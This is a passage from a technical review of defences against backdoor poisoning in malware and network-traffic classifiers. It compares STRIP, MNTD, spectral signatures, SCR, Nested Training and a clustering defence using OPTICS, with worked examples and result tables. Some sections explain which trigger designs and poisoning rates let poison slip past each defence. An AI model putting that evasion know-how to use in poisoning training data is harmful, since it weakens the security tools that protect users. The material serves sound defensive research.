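STRIP (Gao and colleagues, 2019) checks a suspicious input to a trained model by mixing it with many clean samples and measuring how much the model's answers vary. If the answer stays the same, a trigger is probably controlling it. Yang and colleagues tested STRIP on apps, mixing each with 100 others. Against the baseline backdoor, it reached an AUC of 0.80, but it missed 34% of triggered apps when set to reject 15% of clean ones, and 97% when set to reject 3%. Against the selective backdoor, its AUC was between 0.40 and 0.49 for the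 three families they tested.

Part of the problem is how the apps are represented. Each of the 10,000 features is 0 or 1, and an average app has about 50 ones, so adding two apps' features together often produces something unlike any real app. The model's predictions then vary even when a trigger is present.

MNTD (Xu and colleagues, 2021) classifies whole models as clean or backdoored. The defender trains thousands of small models, half clean and half with random backdoors, and sends them all the same queries. The defender then trains another classifier to distinguish the two groups by their answers, and applies it to the suspect model. A step called query tuning also optimises the queries.

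This method was the strongest of the four. It detected the baseline with an AUC of 0.96 and the combined strategy of the 2020 malware attack on EMBER with an AUC of 0.92. The EMBER test used tree models, so a defence can work without seeing inside the classifier. That test also used a poisoning rate of 4% and gave the defender the list of features that an attacker can edit. Against the selective backdoor, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.55 with query tuning. When the team built the triggers into working apps and gave the defender the exact list of 2,171 features available to the attacker, the AUC was still only 0.48 to 0.52.

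MNTD also has practical drawbacks. For each test, Yang and colleagues trained 4,608 models on a clean sample equal to 2% of the training set, or about 12,000 files for EMBER and 2,000 apps for the Android data. A vendor that learned from MNTD that its model had a backdoor would still have to find the poisoned samples or repair the model.

These tests gave the defences a fair chance, since the researchers checked their copy of STRIP on images and configured MNTD on its developers' advice. The baseline is a weaker control than it seems, because its trigger would probably fool clean models too. This is less of a problem for the EMBER result, because the combined trigger has a modest effect and MNTD still found it.

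### Why the methods failed

Severi and colleagues attribute the failures on CTU-13 to the type of network. Image classifiers are usually convolutional networks, which have many layers and learn to detect patterns anywhere in a picture. Security classifiers tend to be small and fully connected, meaning each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The researchers suggest that the activations of such networks have a different structure, in which poisoned and clean samples do not separate.

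This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the cause, because it differed from the usual image tests in its network, data type, number of classes and poisoning method. Testing a larger network on the same traffic, or the same network with relabelled poisoned samples, would have separated these explanations.

The number of classes matters because the methods work within a class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size. If an attacker poisons 1% of the whole dataset and puts all the poison in one class, about 10% of that class is poisoned. In EMBER, the same 1% makes up only 2% of the benign class. An equal overall poisoning rate therefore gives the defender a much weaker signal in security data. This cannot fully explain the failures, though, because spectral signatures also failed on CTU-13 when 5% of all rows were poisoned.

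Results on images give some support to the explanation based on the network, but also show that these methods are unreliable in general. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, tested SPECTRE on a convolutional network and gave it the attacker's target class and the number of poisoned samples. It caught on average 86% of the poison on CIFAR-10 and 66% on each of two harder datasets. Its best results included three of the four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, where it caught at least 97% of the poison, so correct labels alone do not defeat it. On traffic, it caught less than 0.5% of the poison at either poisoning rate. The 400 rows it removed could have held at most 6% of the poison at the 5% rate and 56% at the 0.5% rate.

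Spectral signatures did worse on images. When the *SoK* review ran the method on CIFAR-100, the ASR averaged 41% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 80% at 5% and 95% at 20%. These averages include convolutional networks, so the method can fail on models other than small dense networks. The reviewers used every defence with its default settings and warn that this probably made several look worse than they are.

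The same concern applies to the CTU-13 tests. Severi and colleagues varied the number of rows removed and the size of the clean set, but they describe no search over other settings, such as the layer to inspect or the number of clusters. They chose the cut-off for their own defence by experiment. Better settings might have improved the older methods somewhat. Tuning is less likely to make spectral signatures work, because the rows it scored highest were poisoned no more often than chance, unless another layer separated poisoned rows from clean ones.

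### Whether newer methods still need clean samples

Guo and colleagues proposed a method that handles small amounts of poison by replacing k-means with a density-based algorithm, which finds clusters of any size. For each cluster, the method computes how the average activations differ from those of known benign samples. It then adds this difference to benign samples of other classes and checks whether the network misclassifies them. If it does, the cluster probably carries a trigger. The defender therefore needs known benign samples from every class.

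The 2026 detector SCR still needs clean data, but less of it. It reconstructs the activations of each training sample as a weighted average of those of clean samples from the same class, then subtracts the result. The remainder should be the part that ordinary variation cannot explain. If many samples in a class share the same remainder, SCR flags those that lie furthest in that direction. With 30 clean images per class, it caught more than 99.5% of the poisoned images on average across twelve attacks and wrongly flagged less than 2% of the clean ones. Yang, Huang and colleagues compared it with eight other detectors, of which only SPECTRE and FLARE needed no clean samples. SPECTRE had the help described above, and FLARE caught between 33% and 53% of the poisoned images on average, depending on the dataset.

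Thirty samples per class would mean only 60 files for a malware classifier, which any vendor could verify. But all of these tests used images, and the detector in its published form cannot work with two classes. Before flagging any sample, it measures the strength U of the shared remainder in each class and computes

(U − median) / MAD

where the median is taken over all classes and MAD is the median distance from it. A class counts as suspicious only if the result exceeds 10. With two classes, both lie equally far from the median, so the scores are always 1 and −1 and no class ever qualifies.

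This step also protects clean data. Without it, the detector wrongly flagged 47% to 63% of clean images because it found chance patterns in classes that contained no poison. A vendor could skip the step, since an attacker who wants to hide malware must target the benign class, but a vendor whose data were clean might then throw away half of its benign files. Thirty samples may also be too few. The detector became less accurate with smaller sets because they did not cover the variation within a class. Benign software, which ranges from games to printer drivers, varies far more than photographs of one kind of object.

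## 2021 to 2024: finding poisoned samples by disagreement among many models

Another way to look for poison is to train several models on different parts of the suspect data and compare their outputs. This needs only the outputs, so in principle it works with any type of classifier. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu et al., 2008) used this method to clean the training data of anomaly detectors, which learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag everything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the detector learns to treat that attack as normal. The researchers split 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices, trained a small model on each slice, and used all 100 models to test every packet in the next 100 hours. They discarded a packet if more than a set share of the models flagged it as abnormal. An attack lasting a few hours could corrupt only a few models, and the others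 would outvote them. When trained on the raw traffic, the Anagram detector caught none of the attack packets on any of three servers. After the cleaning it caught all of them, and its false positive rate rose from at most 0.07% to at most 0.34%. When the researchers put the same attack packet into every slice and into the data to be cleaned, detection fell from 100% to between 29 and 38%.

A backdoor attacker could cause the same failure by uploading poisoned files steadily over several months. Later researchers therefore needed another way to make the models disagree.

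### Nested Training

Venkatesan, Sikka and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks and Data Sanitization Mitigations for Machine Learning Models*, developed a method called Nested Training for classifiers that learn from labelled data. Several of the researchers worked at Peraton Labs, an American research company. The abstract and a Peraton poster by Ritu Chadha, *Trusted AI in the Cyber Domain*, outline the procedure:

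1. Train an ensemble of classifiers, each on a different subset of the training samples.
2. Rank the training samples by how much the classifiers disagree about them. With ten classifiers, a 10–0 vote is full agreement and a 5–5 split is the greatest possible disagreement.
3. Add the ranked samples to a training set in sequence, presumably starting with those that cause the least disagreement.
4. Train a new model on the enlarged set and monitor its performance, so that samples that damage the model can be left out.

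The defender uses the ensemble only to clean the data, then deploys a single model trained on the remaining samples. Izmailov, Venkatesan and colleagues (2022), in *Poisoning attacks on machine learning models in cyber systems and mitigation strategies*, describe a more direct version that keeps or removes each sample based on how much the models disagree about it.

The first tests, by Venkatesan and colleagues, used an availability attack, which tries to make a model generally unreliable, rather than a backdoor. Adding mislabelled samples very close to selected training points cut the accuracy of a network intrusion detector from 95% to less than 50%. According to the abstract, an ensemble of ten support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin, withstood poison making up as much as 30% of the training data.

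Disagreement among classifiers is a natural signal for mislabelled poison. A mislabelled sample has a different label from its neighbours, so a classifier trained without it will probably give it the neighbours' label, while one trained on it may repeat the wrong label. Clean-label poison gives a weaker signal because its labels are correct. Splitting the data also does little to dilute the poison. If an attacker poisons 1% of the data and the defender divides it at random into ten parts, about 1% of each part will be poisoned, and all ten classifiers could learn the same backdoor and agree.

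The classifiers could still disagree if some learn the backdoor better than others. A classifier that learned it poorly might mistake benign files with an independent trigger for malware, as clean neural networks often did in Severi and colleagues' 2020 tests, while the others would call them benign. Using this disagreement to find poisoned samples would work less well for combined triggers.

### Why noise affects poisoned samples more

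Ho, Reddy and colleagues adapted Nested Training to the clean-label attack on malware classifiers. Their 2022 paper, *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems*, relies on the observation that poisoned samples are unusually sensitive to small random changes in their feature values.

Chadha explains on the Peraton poster that the attacker puts the trigger in features that strongly influence the model towards a benign verdict, and the poison makes the model overfit to them. Noise in those features should therefore raise the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, more for a poisoned model than for a clean one. In the poster's procedure, the defender ranks the features by importance, adds noise to each in proportion to its importance, puts the noisy samples into the training data, and trains and monitors a new model.

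This could solve a problem with step 4 above. Accuracy on ordinary test data will not reveal that poison has entered the training set, but a sudden rise in loss on noisy samples after a batch of files was added would be a warning. However, the poster presents the noise procedure separately from the ranking by disagreement and does not specify which data the defender uses for monitoring. If those data must be free of poison, the method would still need a clean reference set.

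The argument also assumes that the trigger is in the most important features, so it is weaker against Jigsaw Puzzle.

### The EMBER results

Ho and colleagues tested the method with two model architectures trained on EMBER. They report in the abstract that Nested Training removed most of the poisoned samples and raised accuracy on malware carrying the trigger from 3.42% to 93.2%. Classifiers that had not been poisoned detected only 3.57% of the same kind of malware, and Nested Training again raised the figure to 93.2%.

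If both experiments used the same triggers and models, the clean model would catch 357 of 10,000 malicious files with the trigger, and the poisoned model would catch 342. Almost all the misses would have happened without any poison, so the first result mostly reflects evasion.

Removing poisoned samples also cannot explain most of the rise to 93.2%, because at best it gives the defender the model that clean data would have produced, and that model caught 3.57% of the files. Training on noisy samples may have taught the model to rely less on exact values of the most important features, which could also protect it against evasion. Or the cleaning may have removed so many benign files that the model became more likely to call anything malicious. The FPR and the accuracy on clean files would help to distinguish between these explanations, but the abstract includes neither.

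The 93.2% is therefore better evidence that the method defends against files that look benign than that it removes backdoors. A test of backdoor removal would need a trigger that usually fails on a clean model.

Reddy, Venkatesan and colleagues published an improved version of Nested Training for malware classifiers in 2023. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) cites it with the earlier papers as evidence that a set of modified models disagrees more on poisoned and evasive samples than on legitimate data.

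### What the method costs

In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) describe disagreement within an ensemble as the main existing approach to poisoned malware data. They object that it does not help someone who buys a classifier as a service or already has a trained model to repair.

Severi and colleagues raise a different objection in their 2024 defence paper. They write that Nested Training takes a lot of computation and makes the model perform worse, but they give no figures and did not include it among the methods they ran on CTU-13. Three of them, Izmailov, Alina Oprea and Michael De Lucia, had also worked on the early Nested Training research. In the abstract of the 2022 paper, those three and their co-authors claimed that the method had a "very limited performance penalty". That abstract gives no figure for the penalty either, and it concerns mislabelled samples, which are easier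 to separate from good data.

Suppose a vendor trains ten ensemble members on nearly all of the data, then builds the final training set in ten equal steps, training a new model at each step. If training time grows in proportion to the amount of data, the ten steps take as long as 5.5 full training runs, bringing the total to 15.5 with the ensemble. At Anderson and Roth's training times, that is roughly 47 hours for the tree model and 155 days for MalConv, unless the vendor trains many models at once. Training on smaller subsets would take less time. The computing time therefore seems acceptable for tree ensembles but a serious obstacle for large neural networks, especially if the vendor retrains often.

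The loss of accuracy may be harder to avoid. Classifiers also disagree about clean files that are hard to judge, such as a harmless program that resembles malware. A vendor that discards these files loses the examples a model needs to learn the boundary between benign and malicious, and may get more false alarms on unusual software. Keeping them is also risky, because Utomo and colleagues found that poison in malware-like benign files makes the attack stronger. They list Nested Training among the known defences but tested only isolation forest, HDBSCAN and spectral signatures, so their results do not show how well an ensemble would deal with such poison.

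### Poison that arrives with changing traffic

Retraining makes it harder to tell poison from legitimate data. When a company installs a new application, the application's traffic looks unlike the old training data. Researchers call this concept drift, and the usual response is to collect the unfamiliar samples and retrain on them. Samples carrying a trigger can look unfamiliar too, so a drift detector may select them for the next training set.

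Yudin and colleagues addressed this problem for a defender whose model already has a backdoor. The defender has only one model, so there is no ensemble to compare. They instead make many altered copies of each input and measure how much the model's output changes:

1. Record the model's logit for the malicious class, which is its raw score before conversion to a probability.
2. Choose the M most important features, according to SHAP, and replace their values with those of a random training sample.
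3. Repeat this many times and average the logits.
4. Repeat the process for larger values of M.

If s(M) is the average logit after M replacements, the measure is

change(M) = 100 × |s(M) − s(0)| / |s(0)|

Malware with a trigger passes as benign only because of the trigger. Once the replacements destroy it, the verdict should flip, producing a large change. Ordinary samples should change least because many features support their verdict, and drifting samples should fall in between. One weakness is that the formula divides by the starting logit, so a small shift can produce a huge percentage change when that logit is close to zero.

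The first test used the USTC-TFC2016 dataset, which contains traffic from ordinary applications and botnets. The researchers turned the raw bytes of each session into a 28 by 28 pixel image and classified it with a convolutional network. They left one application or botnet out of training each time to imitate drift, and poisoned 5% of the benign training samples with a 100-byte trigger. Of the twelve models they trained, they kept the eight whose attack success rate exceeded 75%.

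With Gmail left out and a trigger made of rare values, replacing 100 bytes changed the logit by about 225% for poisoned samples, 150% for Gmail and 25 to 75% for familiar traffic. When the researchers left out the Tinba botnet instead, poisoned samples still stood out, but Tinba looked like the familiar traffic. The best cut-off for calling a sample poisoned was a change of about 140 to 160%. Gmail's average falls in that range, so a defender using this cut-off at the same noise level could reject much of the new application's legitimate traffic. The researchers found the range using samples they knew were poisoned, which a real defender may not have.

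Their comparison with DUBIOUS, an earlier detector by Yudin and Izmailov, shows how much drift can increase errors. DUBIOUS also alters inputs, but it compares the results with stored records from known clean samples. On the botnet data it caught 96% of poisoned samples, but its overall error rate was 32%, mostly because it flagged benign traffic. On the Gmail traffic left out of training, the error rate rose to 72%.

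The second test used 152,188 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, with a 2% poisoning rate and triggers of 30 features. The drifting samples were malware from families missing from the training data, and the model was not significantly better than random guessing at classifying them. Poisoned apps again showed the largest change and drifting ones the second largest. But this time the researchers replaced features with values from benign apps because they knew that all the drifting samples were malware, which a defender sorting new samples would not know. Each app also needed 10,000 altered copies at every noise level, which is a lot of computation for a product that has to judge files quickly.

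Both tests used neural networks, but the calculation needs only raw scores and a feature ranking. A tree ensemble can also supply these. Only one of the eight traffic models had a trigger from the combined strategy, which produces the triggers that blend in best, and the Android test had none, so the method has had little testing against such triggers.

The method is also better suited to blocking triggered malware than to cleaning the training data for the next model. Clean-label poisoned samples are benign even without the trigger, so the verdict is less likely to flip when the replacements destroy it. *DBMAP* (Yudin and Izmailov, 2024) continued this work with a detector whose perturbations are designed to work across different types of data.

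## 2024: clustering benign samples on their most important features

Nested Training ranks individual samples by how much an ensemble disagrees about them, which works poorly if every member has learned the same clean-label backdoor. In their 2024 defence paper, Severi and colleagues also build up a training set in stages, but they add whole groups of similar samples, starting with one that is unlikely to contain poison. The early models are therefore unlikely to train on the trigger, and poisoned samples should differ from their training data. Severi and colleagues presented the shortened 2025 version at the IEEE Military Communications Conference.

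The defence cleans the training data before the final model exists. It has five steps:

1. Rank the features by importance and keep only the top few.
2. Cluster the samples labelled benign on those features.
3. Train a model on the largest cluster and all the malicious samples, measure its average loss on every other cluster, add the clusters with the lowest loss, and repeat.
4. Stop when the clean set contains 80% of the clusters.
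5. Discard the remaining clusters, or overwrite their important features, and train the final model.

### Keeping a few influential features

A trigger covers very few features. For example, poisoned traffic rows might have identical values in 8 of 1,100 features and differ in the rest as much as any other rows do. If every feature contributes equally to the squared distance between rows, the shared trigger reduces that distance by 8/1,100, or 0.7%, which is too little for a clustering algorithm to detect. If the algorithm uses only four features and all four belong to the trigger, the distance between poisoned rows is zero.

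To choose the features, the defender trains a surrogate, a cheap decision tree that stands in for the real classifier, and measures how much each feature helps it separate the classes. The measure is entropy, which describes how mixed a group of samples is. If a share p of the group is malicious, its entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A group with equal numbers of malicious and benign samples has an entropy of 1, and a group with only one class has an entropy of 0. Suppose the tree splits 100 evenly mixed samples by whether they show more than 20 outside addresses, producing one group of 50 with 45 malicious samples and another group of 50 with 5. Each group has an entropy of 0.47, so the split reduces entropy by 0.53. A feature's importance is the sum of these reductions over all the splits that use it, weighted by the number of samples that reach each split.

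Severi and colleagues kept 4 of about 1,100 features for the CTU-13 traffic and 16 of about 2,300 for EMBER. Keeping more features makes the defender's selection more likely to include part of the trigger, but makes clusters harder to find. In the 2025 text, they suggest adjusting the number until the clustering gives a sensible number of clusters. A defender can do this without knowing where the poison is, although they do not define "sensible".

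An attacker ranks the features by influence to choose a trigger, and the defender can compute much the same ranking. The training data may already contain poisoned samples, but they should matter little because they are few and would, if anything, make the trigger features look more important.

The overlap between the two rankings is less certain for files than for traffic. An attacker who needs working programs can directly edit only 17 of EMBER's features, and the defender's 16 most important features may include some outside that set. Poisoned files would differ from one another in those features, as ordinary files do, so they would form a looser group.

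The algorithm printed in the 2025 text is also unclear about this step, because it gives the ranking function only the samples labelled benign. A decision tree cannot rank features using a single class, since the entropy is zero before the first split and every feature scores zero. The line is probably shorthand for training the tree on both classes and then reducing the benign samples to the chosen features for clustering.

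### Finding crowded regions with OPTICS

The defender clusters only the samples labelled benign, since clean-label poison is confined to that class.

K-means would be a poor choice for this clustering. Harmless software and traffic form many groups of different sizes, and the defender does not know how many. K-means also tends to split large groups before it isolates small ones. Suppose 600 clean samples follow a bell curve along one feature, and 20 poisoned samples sit together to one side. With two clusters, k-means minimizes the total squared distance to the cluster centres. Cutting through the 600 gives a smaller total than separating the 20, unless the poisoned samples are more than about 5.5 standard deviations from the centre of the clean ones.

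Density-based clustering instead defines a cluster as a crowded region surrounded by emptier space. In the simplest version, the defender sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A sample with at least that many neighbours within the radius is a core sample. Core samples within the radius of each other join the same cluster, along with their neighbours, and samples outside the radius of every core sample count as noise. The clusters can have any shape or size, and the defender does not have to choose how many there are.

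However, a single radius suits only one level of density. Poisoned samples may be extremely close together, while harmless programs from small developers may form a loose group. A radius short enough to separate the poison from its neighbours could cause the loose group to be labelled as noise, and a longer one could merge the poison with nearby samples.

OPTICS, the algorithm that Severi and colleagues chose, does not commit to one radius. For each sample, it computes a core distance, which is the distance to a neighbour of a set rank, such as the tenth nearest. The reachability distance of a sample p from a sample o is

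reachability(p, o) = max(core distance of o, distance between o and p)

If o has a core distance of 0.3, samples 0.1 and 0.8 away from it have reachability distances of 0.3 and 0.8. The algorithm moves from sample to sample, always choosing the unvisited one with the smallest reachability distance, and records these distances in order. The distances stay low within a crowded region and jump when the algorithm crosses emptier space, so clusters appear as valleys on a plot. Poisoned samples with nearly identical trigger values should form a deep, narrow valley.

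Clustering on only a few features is also faster. EMBER's 300,000 benign files form about 45 billion pairs. An index can let the algorithm skip most of these pairs, but it helps less as the number of features grows.

OPTICS outputs an ordering, so the defender needs another rule to decide where each cluster begins and ends. Hahsler and Piekenbrock describe two such rules in the documentation for an R implementation. One cuts the plot at a fixed distance, which brings back the single radius. The other looks for slopes steeper than a chosen threshold, so it can find clusters of different densities. Severi and colleagues write that OPTICS infers the number of clusters automatically, but they don't give the settings in either version of their paper. They also don't state in the 2025 text whether the defender rescales the features first. Without rescaling, a feature measured in bytes could outweigh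 one that counts connections. These choices matter because the later steps add, score and discard whole clusters.

Neither version mentions noise points, which the defender could treat in at least three ways:

- Discard them. This removes any poisoned samples among them, but also rare harmless software.
- Keep them in the clean set. This saves the rare software, but a poisoned group too small to count as a cluster would get into the training data unexamined. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, CTU-13 has only about 143 poisoned rows, so a high minimum cluster size could have this effect.
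- Treat them as one more cluster. The average loss of such a mixed group would tell the defender little about any sample in it. If benign software is varied enough, the noise could even be the largest group, and the defence would then start from it.

### Growing the clean set from the largest cluster

The largest cluster joins all the malicious samples to form the first clean set. The attacker controls few samples, so the biggest group of benign samples is probably genuine. The defender trains a model on this set and computes its average loss on each remaining cluster. If the model gives a benign sample a probability q of being malicious, the usual log loss is

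−ln(1 − q)

The loss is 0.05 when the model gives a sample a 5% probability of being malicious, and 1.6 when it gives 80%. The samples are all labeled benign, so a high average loss means the model tends to classify the cluster's samples as malware.

Poisoned clusters should have a high loss because the first model has seen many kinds of malware but only one kind of harmless sample. It may classify anything unfamiliar as malicious, including a combination of trigger values that rarely occurs in real files. Many clean clusters also have a high loss at this stage, so the defender retrains after each addition. Each new cluster shows the model another kind of harmless data, which should lower its loss on similar clusters. The loss on poisoned clusters should fall less, because few clean samples share their trigger values.

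In each round, Severi and colleagues add the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss. Adding one cluster at a time would give the most detail, but the defender would have to train a new model for each. Reaching 80% of the clusters takes about 16 rounds, whether there are 100 clusters or 10,000.

The defence judges each cluster by its average loss, so it works only if the clustering separates poisoned samples from clean ones. Suppose 20 poisoned samples with a loss of 1.6 share a cluster with 1,980 clean samples with a loss of 0.1. The cluster's average loss is 0.115, close to the 0.1 of an entirely clean cluster.

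This is the main concern with triggers made from values that occur together in real files. When Utomo and colleagues ran isolation forest on EMBER 2018 files with such triggers, it detected fewer than 0.1% of the poisoned files. Density-based clustering has an advantage here because it detects dense groups rather than outliers. But a dense group of poisoned files helps the defender only if OPTICS separates it from the genuine files around it.

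If a trigger already fools a clean model, the poisoned samples also have a low loss, so their cluster would join the clean set early and stay in the data. But the trigger would have let much of the malware through even without the poisoned samples.

### An example with ten clusters

Suppose a training set has 500 malicious and 1,000 benign samples, and 20 of the benign ones are poisoned. OPTICS groups the benign samples into ten clusters. Cluster A has 600 samples, cluster J contains only the 20 poisoned ones, and the other eight hold 380 clean samples. One of these eight, cluster I, contains 35 copies and versions of a company's internal tool. The tool looks suspicious because it compresses its own code, as much malware does.

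Five percent of ten clusters is half a cluster, so the defender adds one per round. The first model trains on cluster A and the 500 malicious samples. The losses below are invented.

| Round | Cluster added | Samples in it | Its loss | Loss of I (internal tool) | Loss of J (poison) | Benign samples now in the clean set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 100 | 0.08 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 700 |
| 2 | C | 80 | 0.12 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 780 |
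| 3 | D | 50 | 0.18 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 830 |
| 4 | E | 60 | 0.21 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 890 |
| 5 | F | 25 | 0.33 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 915 |
| 6 | G | 18 | 0.41 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 933 |
| 7 | H | 12 | 0.62 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 945 |

The defender stops after seven rounds, when the clean set contains eight of the ten clusters (80%). Discarding the other two, I and J, removes all 20 poisoned samples and 35 of the 980 clean benign samples (3.6%). The final model trains on 945 benign and 500 malicious samples.

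The loss seems small as a percentage, but it includes every example of the company's internal tool, so the final model may flag that tool as malware. The overall false positive rate could stay low while the company gets an alarm on every computer that runs the tool.

The number of clean samples the defender loses depends on which clean cluster is left at the end. The defender would have lost only 12 if that cluster had been H, and 100 if it had been B. A company with many clusters of similar size would lose more, because 20% of its clusters could hold about 20% of its benign samples.

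### Deciding when to stop

Severi and colleagues chose the 80% threshold by experiment. It is simple, but it always discards about a fifth of the clusters, even if nobody has poisoned the data. Without cluster J in the example, the defender would have nine clusters and might stop at seven, discarding the 47 clean samples in clusters H and I for no benefit. Stopping later keeps more clean data but increases the risk of letting in poisoned samples. The best stopping point in the example was nine clusters, but a defender who does not know which clusters are poisoned cannot tell that.

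The printed algorithm also leaves unclear when to stop. Its loop compares the benign clusters collected so far with the full training set, which includes the malware, so the two can never be equal. The 80% rule appears only in the text.

The 2024 paper also describes a rule that does not require a fixed share, which the 2025 text leaves out. The defender measures how much the loss changes as clusters join the training set and looks for unusual changes using a z-score:

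z = (change for this cluster − average change) / standard deviation of the changes

This would let the defender keep a high-loss cluster that behaves normally and reject a suspicious one. It would also avoid automatically discarding data when there is no poison.

The two passages of the 2024 paper that describe the rule leave unclear whether an unusually high or an unusually low score marks a cluster as suspicious. Poisoned samples probably start with a high loss that falls sharply once training includes them, because they all train the model on the same values. Their score would then be large and positive if the defender subtracts the new loss from the old one, and negative if the subtraction goes the other way. With the wrong sign, the defender could keep the poison and discard clusters whose loss barely changed, which are probably ordinary. Flagging both extremes would avoid this mistake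 but would probably discard more clean data.

The rule also needs many clusters. With ten clusters and the sample standard deviation, no z-score can exceed 2.85, so a common cut-off of 3 would never flag anything. If the poison falls into several clusters that all change sharply, they raise the standard deviation and so lower one another's z-scores.

The 2025 text lists a GitHub repository for the code. Working code would show which sign the rule uses, how the defence handles noise points and which samples the ranking tree trains on.

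### Discarding or patching the remaining clusters

The simplest way to deal with the remaining clusters is to discard them, which Severi and colleagues call filtering. This removes every poisoned sample in them, along with rare but legitimate patterns. In the alternative, patching, the defender keeps the samples but replaces the values of their most important features with values drawn at random from the clean set.

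Patching suits clean-label attacks because the poisoned samples are benign. Once the trigger is removed, the rest of the sample is a correctly labelled example of harmless software or traffic. If the attacker had labelled malware as benign, patching would leave mislabelled malware in the training data.

The number of features to patch, |P|, must be at least as large as the number used for clustering, |F|. The traffic trigger covers eight features, but the defence clusters CTU-13 on only four. A few trigger features may be enough to find the suspicious rows, but replacing only the four clustering features could leave half of the trigger in place, and a model could still learn to associate that half with benign traffic. Severi and colleagues do not give a value for |P| in the 2025 text.

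If some poisoned samples slipped into the clean set, the replacement values may include trigger values, but they are unlikely to rebuild the whole trigger. If 1% of the clean set is poisoned and the defender draws values for eight features separately, the chance that all eight come from poisoned samples is 0.01⁸, or one in 10 quadrillion. The chance of rebuilding the trigger is higher if its values are also common in clean data, as the combined strategy is designed to ensure.

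Drawing each value separately can also create samples that could not exist. A traffic row might show three connections in total but twelve distinct outside addresses. The 2025 text suggests that generative models for tables could produce more realistic values in future.

In the ten-cluster example, patching would keep all 1,000 benign samples but alter values in 55 of them. The 35 samples of the internal tool would keep most of their features, so the final model would still learn something about the tool. But if the values that made the tool look suspicious were among those patched, the model would not be trained on them and could still misclassify the unpatched tool. In tests on the tree model, patching had a slightly higher average F1 score than filtering, although filtering did better at three of the five poisoning rates. Patching also usually left more of the backdoor in place.

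### What the defence assumes instead

The defence does not need a clean reference set. It does not use the model's internals, so it can work with any classifier that can be retrained and gives a score from which to compute a loss, including gradient-boosted trees. Unlike Neural Cleanse, it works with two classes.

The defence has no verified clean set, so it assumes that the largest cluster is clean. This is reasonable on CTU-13, where 0.5% poisoning means 714 rows and common kinds of traffic should have far more. It is less safe on EMBER, where an attacker poisoning at a 2% rate adds 12,000 files, or 4% of the benign class. Benign software is so varied that OPTICS might divide it into clusters that are each smaller than that. The poison would then be the largest cluster, and the first model would learn the backdoor. The defender would then rank the clean clusters by how well they match the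 poison, and might discard those that differ most from it. Having analysts check a few files from the largest cluster could reduce this risk, and would take far less work than verifying a reference set.

The other assumptions concern the poison itself:

The method assumes that only samples labelled benign are poisoned, and it adds the malicious samples to every training set without checking them. If an attacker could get a trigger into samples labelled malicious, the model might learn to flag harmless files that carry it. The assumption is safest when the attacker wants to hide malware.

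The defence assumes that the trigger is in the most important features, which are the ones the defender examines. If it is not, the poisoned samples do not form their own group but are scattered across genuine clusters, where their effect on the average loss is hard to see. An attacker who knows about the defence could choose less important features, but Severi and colleagues expect this to weaken the attack.

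**The poisoned clusters are few.** If more than a fifth of the clusters are poisoned, some of them must enter the clean set under the 80% rule. In the example, if the 20 poisoned samples formed three clusters, there would be twelve in all, and a defender who stopped at ten would admit at least one poisoned cluster. The number of poisoned clusters matters more than the number of poisoned samples, and it depends partly on OPTICS settings that the papers do not report.

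The defence also assumes that retraining is fast. On EMBER, each scoring model trains on all 300,000 malicious files and a growing share of the benign ones. The 16 rounds therefore take as much computation as 8 to 16 full training runs, plus one for the final model. Anderson and Roth's tree model takes three hours to train, so the total would be roughly 27 to 51 hours without parallel training, similar to the estimate for Nested Training. Severi and colleagues consider the training time reasonable for decision trees and small neural networks. A vendor whose neural network is slow to train could try scoring the clusters with a tree model and training the network only once, on the cleaned data. But the published algorithm uses the same training function for scoring and for the final model, and a cluster that a tree model scores as suspicious may not get a suspicious score from a neural network.

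## 2024 to 2025: what the clustering defence achieved

In tests, the clustering defence removed nearly all of the backdoor from a tree-based traffic classifier, though the drawbacks varied with the poisoning rate. It did much worse when the classifier was a neural network and when the trigger imitated benign traffic. On malware files, discarding the suspicious clusters worked fairly well, but patching them sometimes left the backdoor as strong as before.

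### The tests

The traffic tests use the Neris botnet data in CTU-13, prepared as in the 2023 attack paper. In that paper, Severi and colleagues describe about nine million connections from three capture periods, with far more benign traffic than malicious. They trained on two periods and split the last one, keeping 85% for testing and giving the attacker 15% for designing the trigger.

To test the defence, Severi and colleagues poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the training rows, or roughly 143 to 7,152 rows. At each rate they ran the attack with five random seeds and two ways of choosing the trigger features, entropy and SHAP, so each figure is an average of ten runs. They attacked gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network, using either the full trigger or the stealthier generated one.

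The malware tests in the 2024 version of the paper were smaller. Severi and colleagues used only two random seeds and a tenth of EMBER, about 60,000 labelled files, so 1% poisoning meant 600 files.

In the main experiments, the defender uses the fixed 80% threshold and then filters or patches the remaining clusters. If the researchers chose that threshold on the same traffic data, the CTU-13 results will be somewhat better than a vendor could expect on new data.

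### Trees on network traffic

The table shows the results for the tree model and the full trigger. The last two columns convert the reported FPR into false alarms per million benign rows.

| Poisoning rate | ASR, no defence | ASR, filtering | ASR, patching | F1, filtering | F1, patching | False alarms, filtering | False alarms, patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.70% | 0% | 0% | 85.9% | 90.6% | 2,100 | 800 |
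| 0.5% | 85.80% | 6.45% | 10.95% | 94.8% | 93.2% | 400 | 500 |
| 1% | 88.45% | 0.15% | 9.75% | 95.4% | 93.4% | 400 | 300 |
| 2% | 85.75% | 0% | 9.30% | 87.1% | 92.6% | 1,800 | 500 |
| 5% | 79.90% | 0% | 10.95% | 96.5% | 95.3% | 200 | 0 |

Filtering nearly eliminated the backdoor at four of the five poisoning rates. Because the trigger largely stopped working after filtering, evasion can explain little of the original 51 to 88% attack success rate for this trigger and model.

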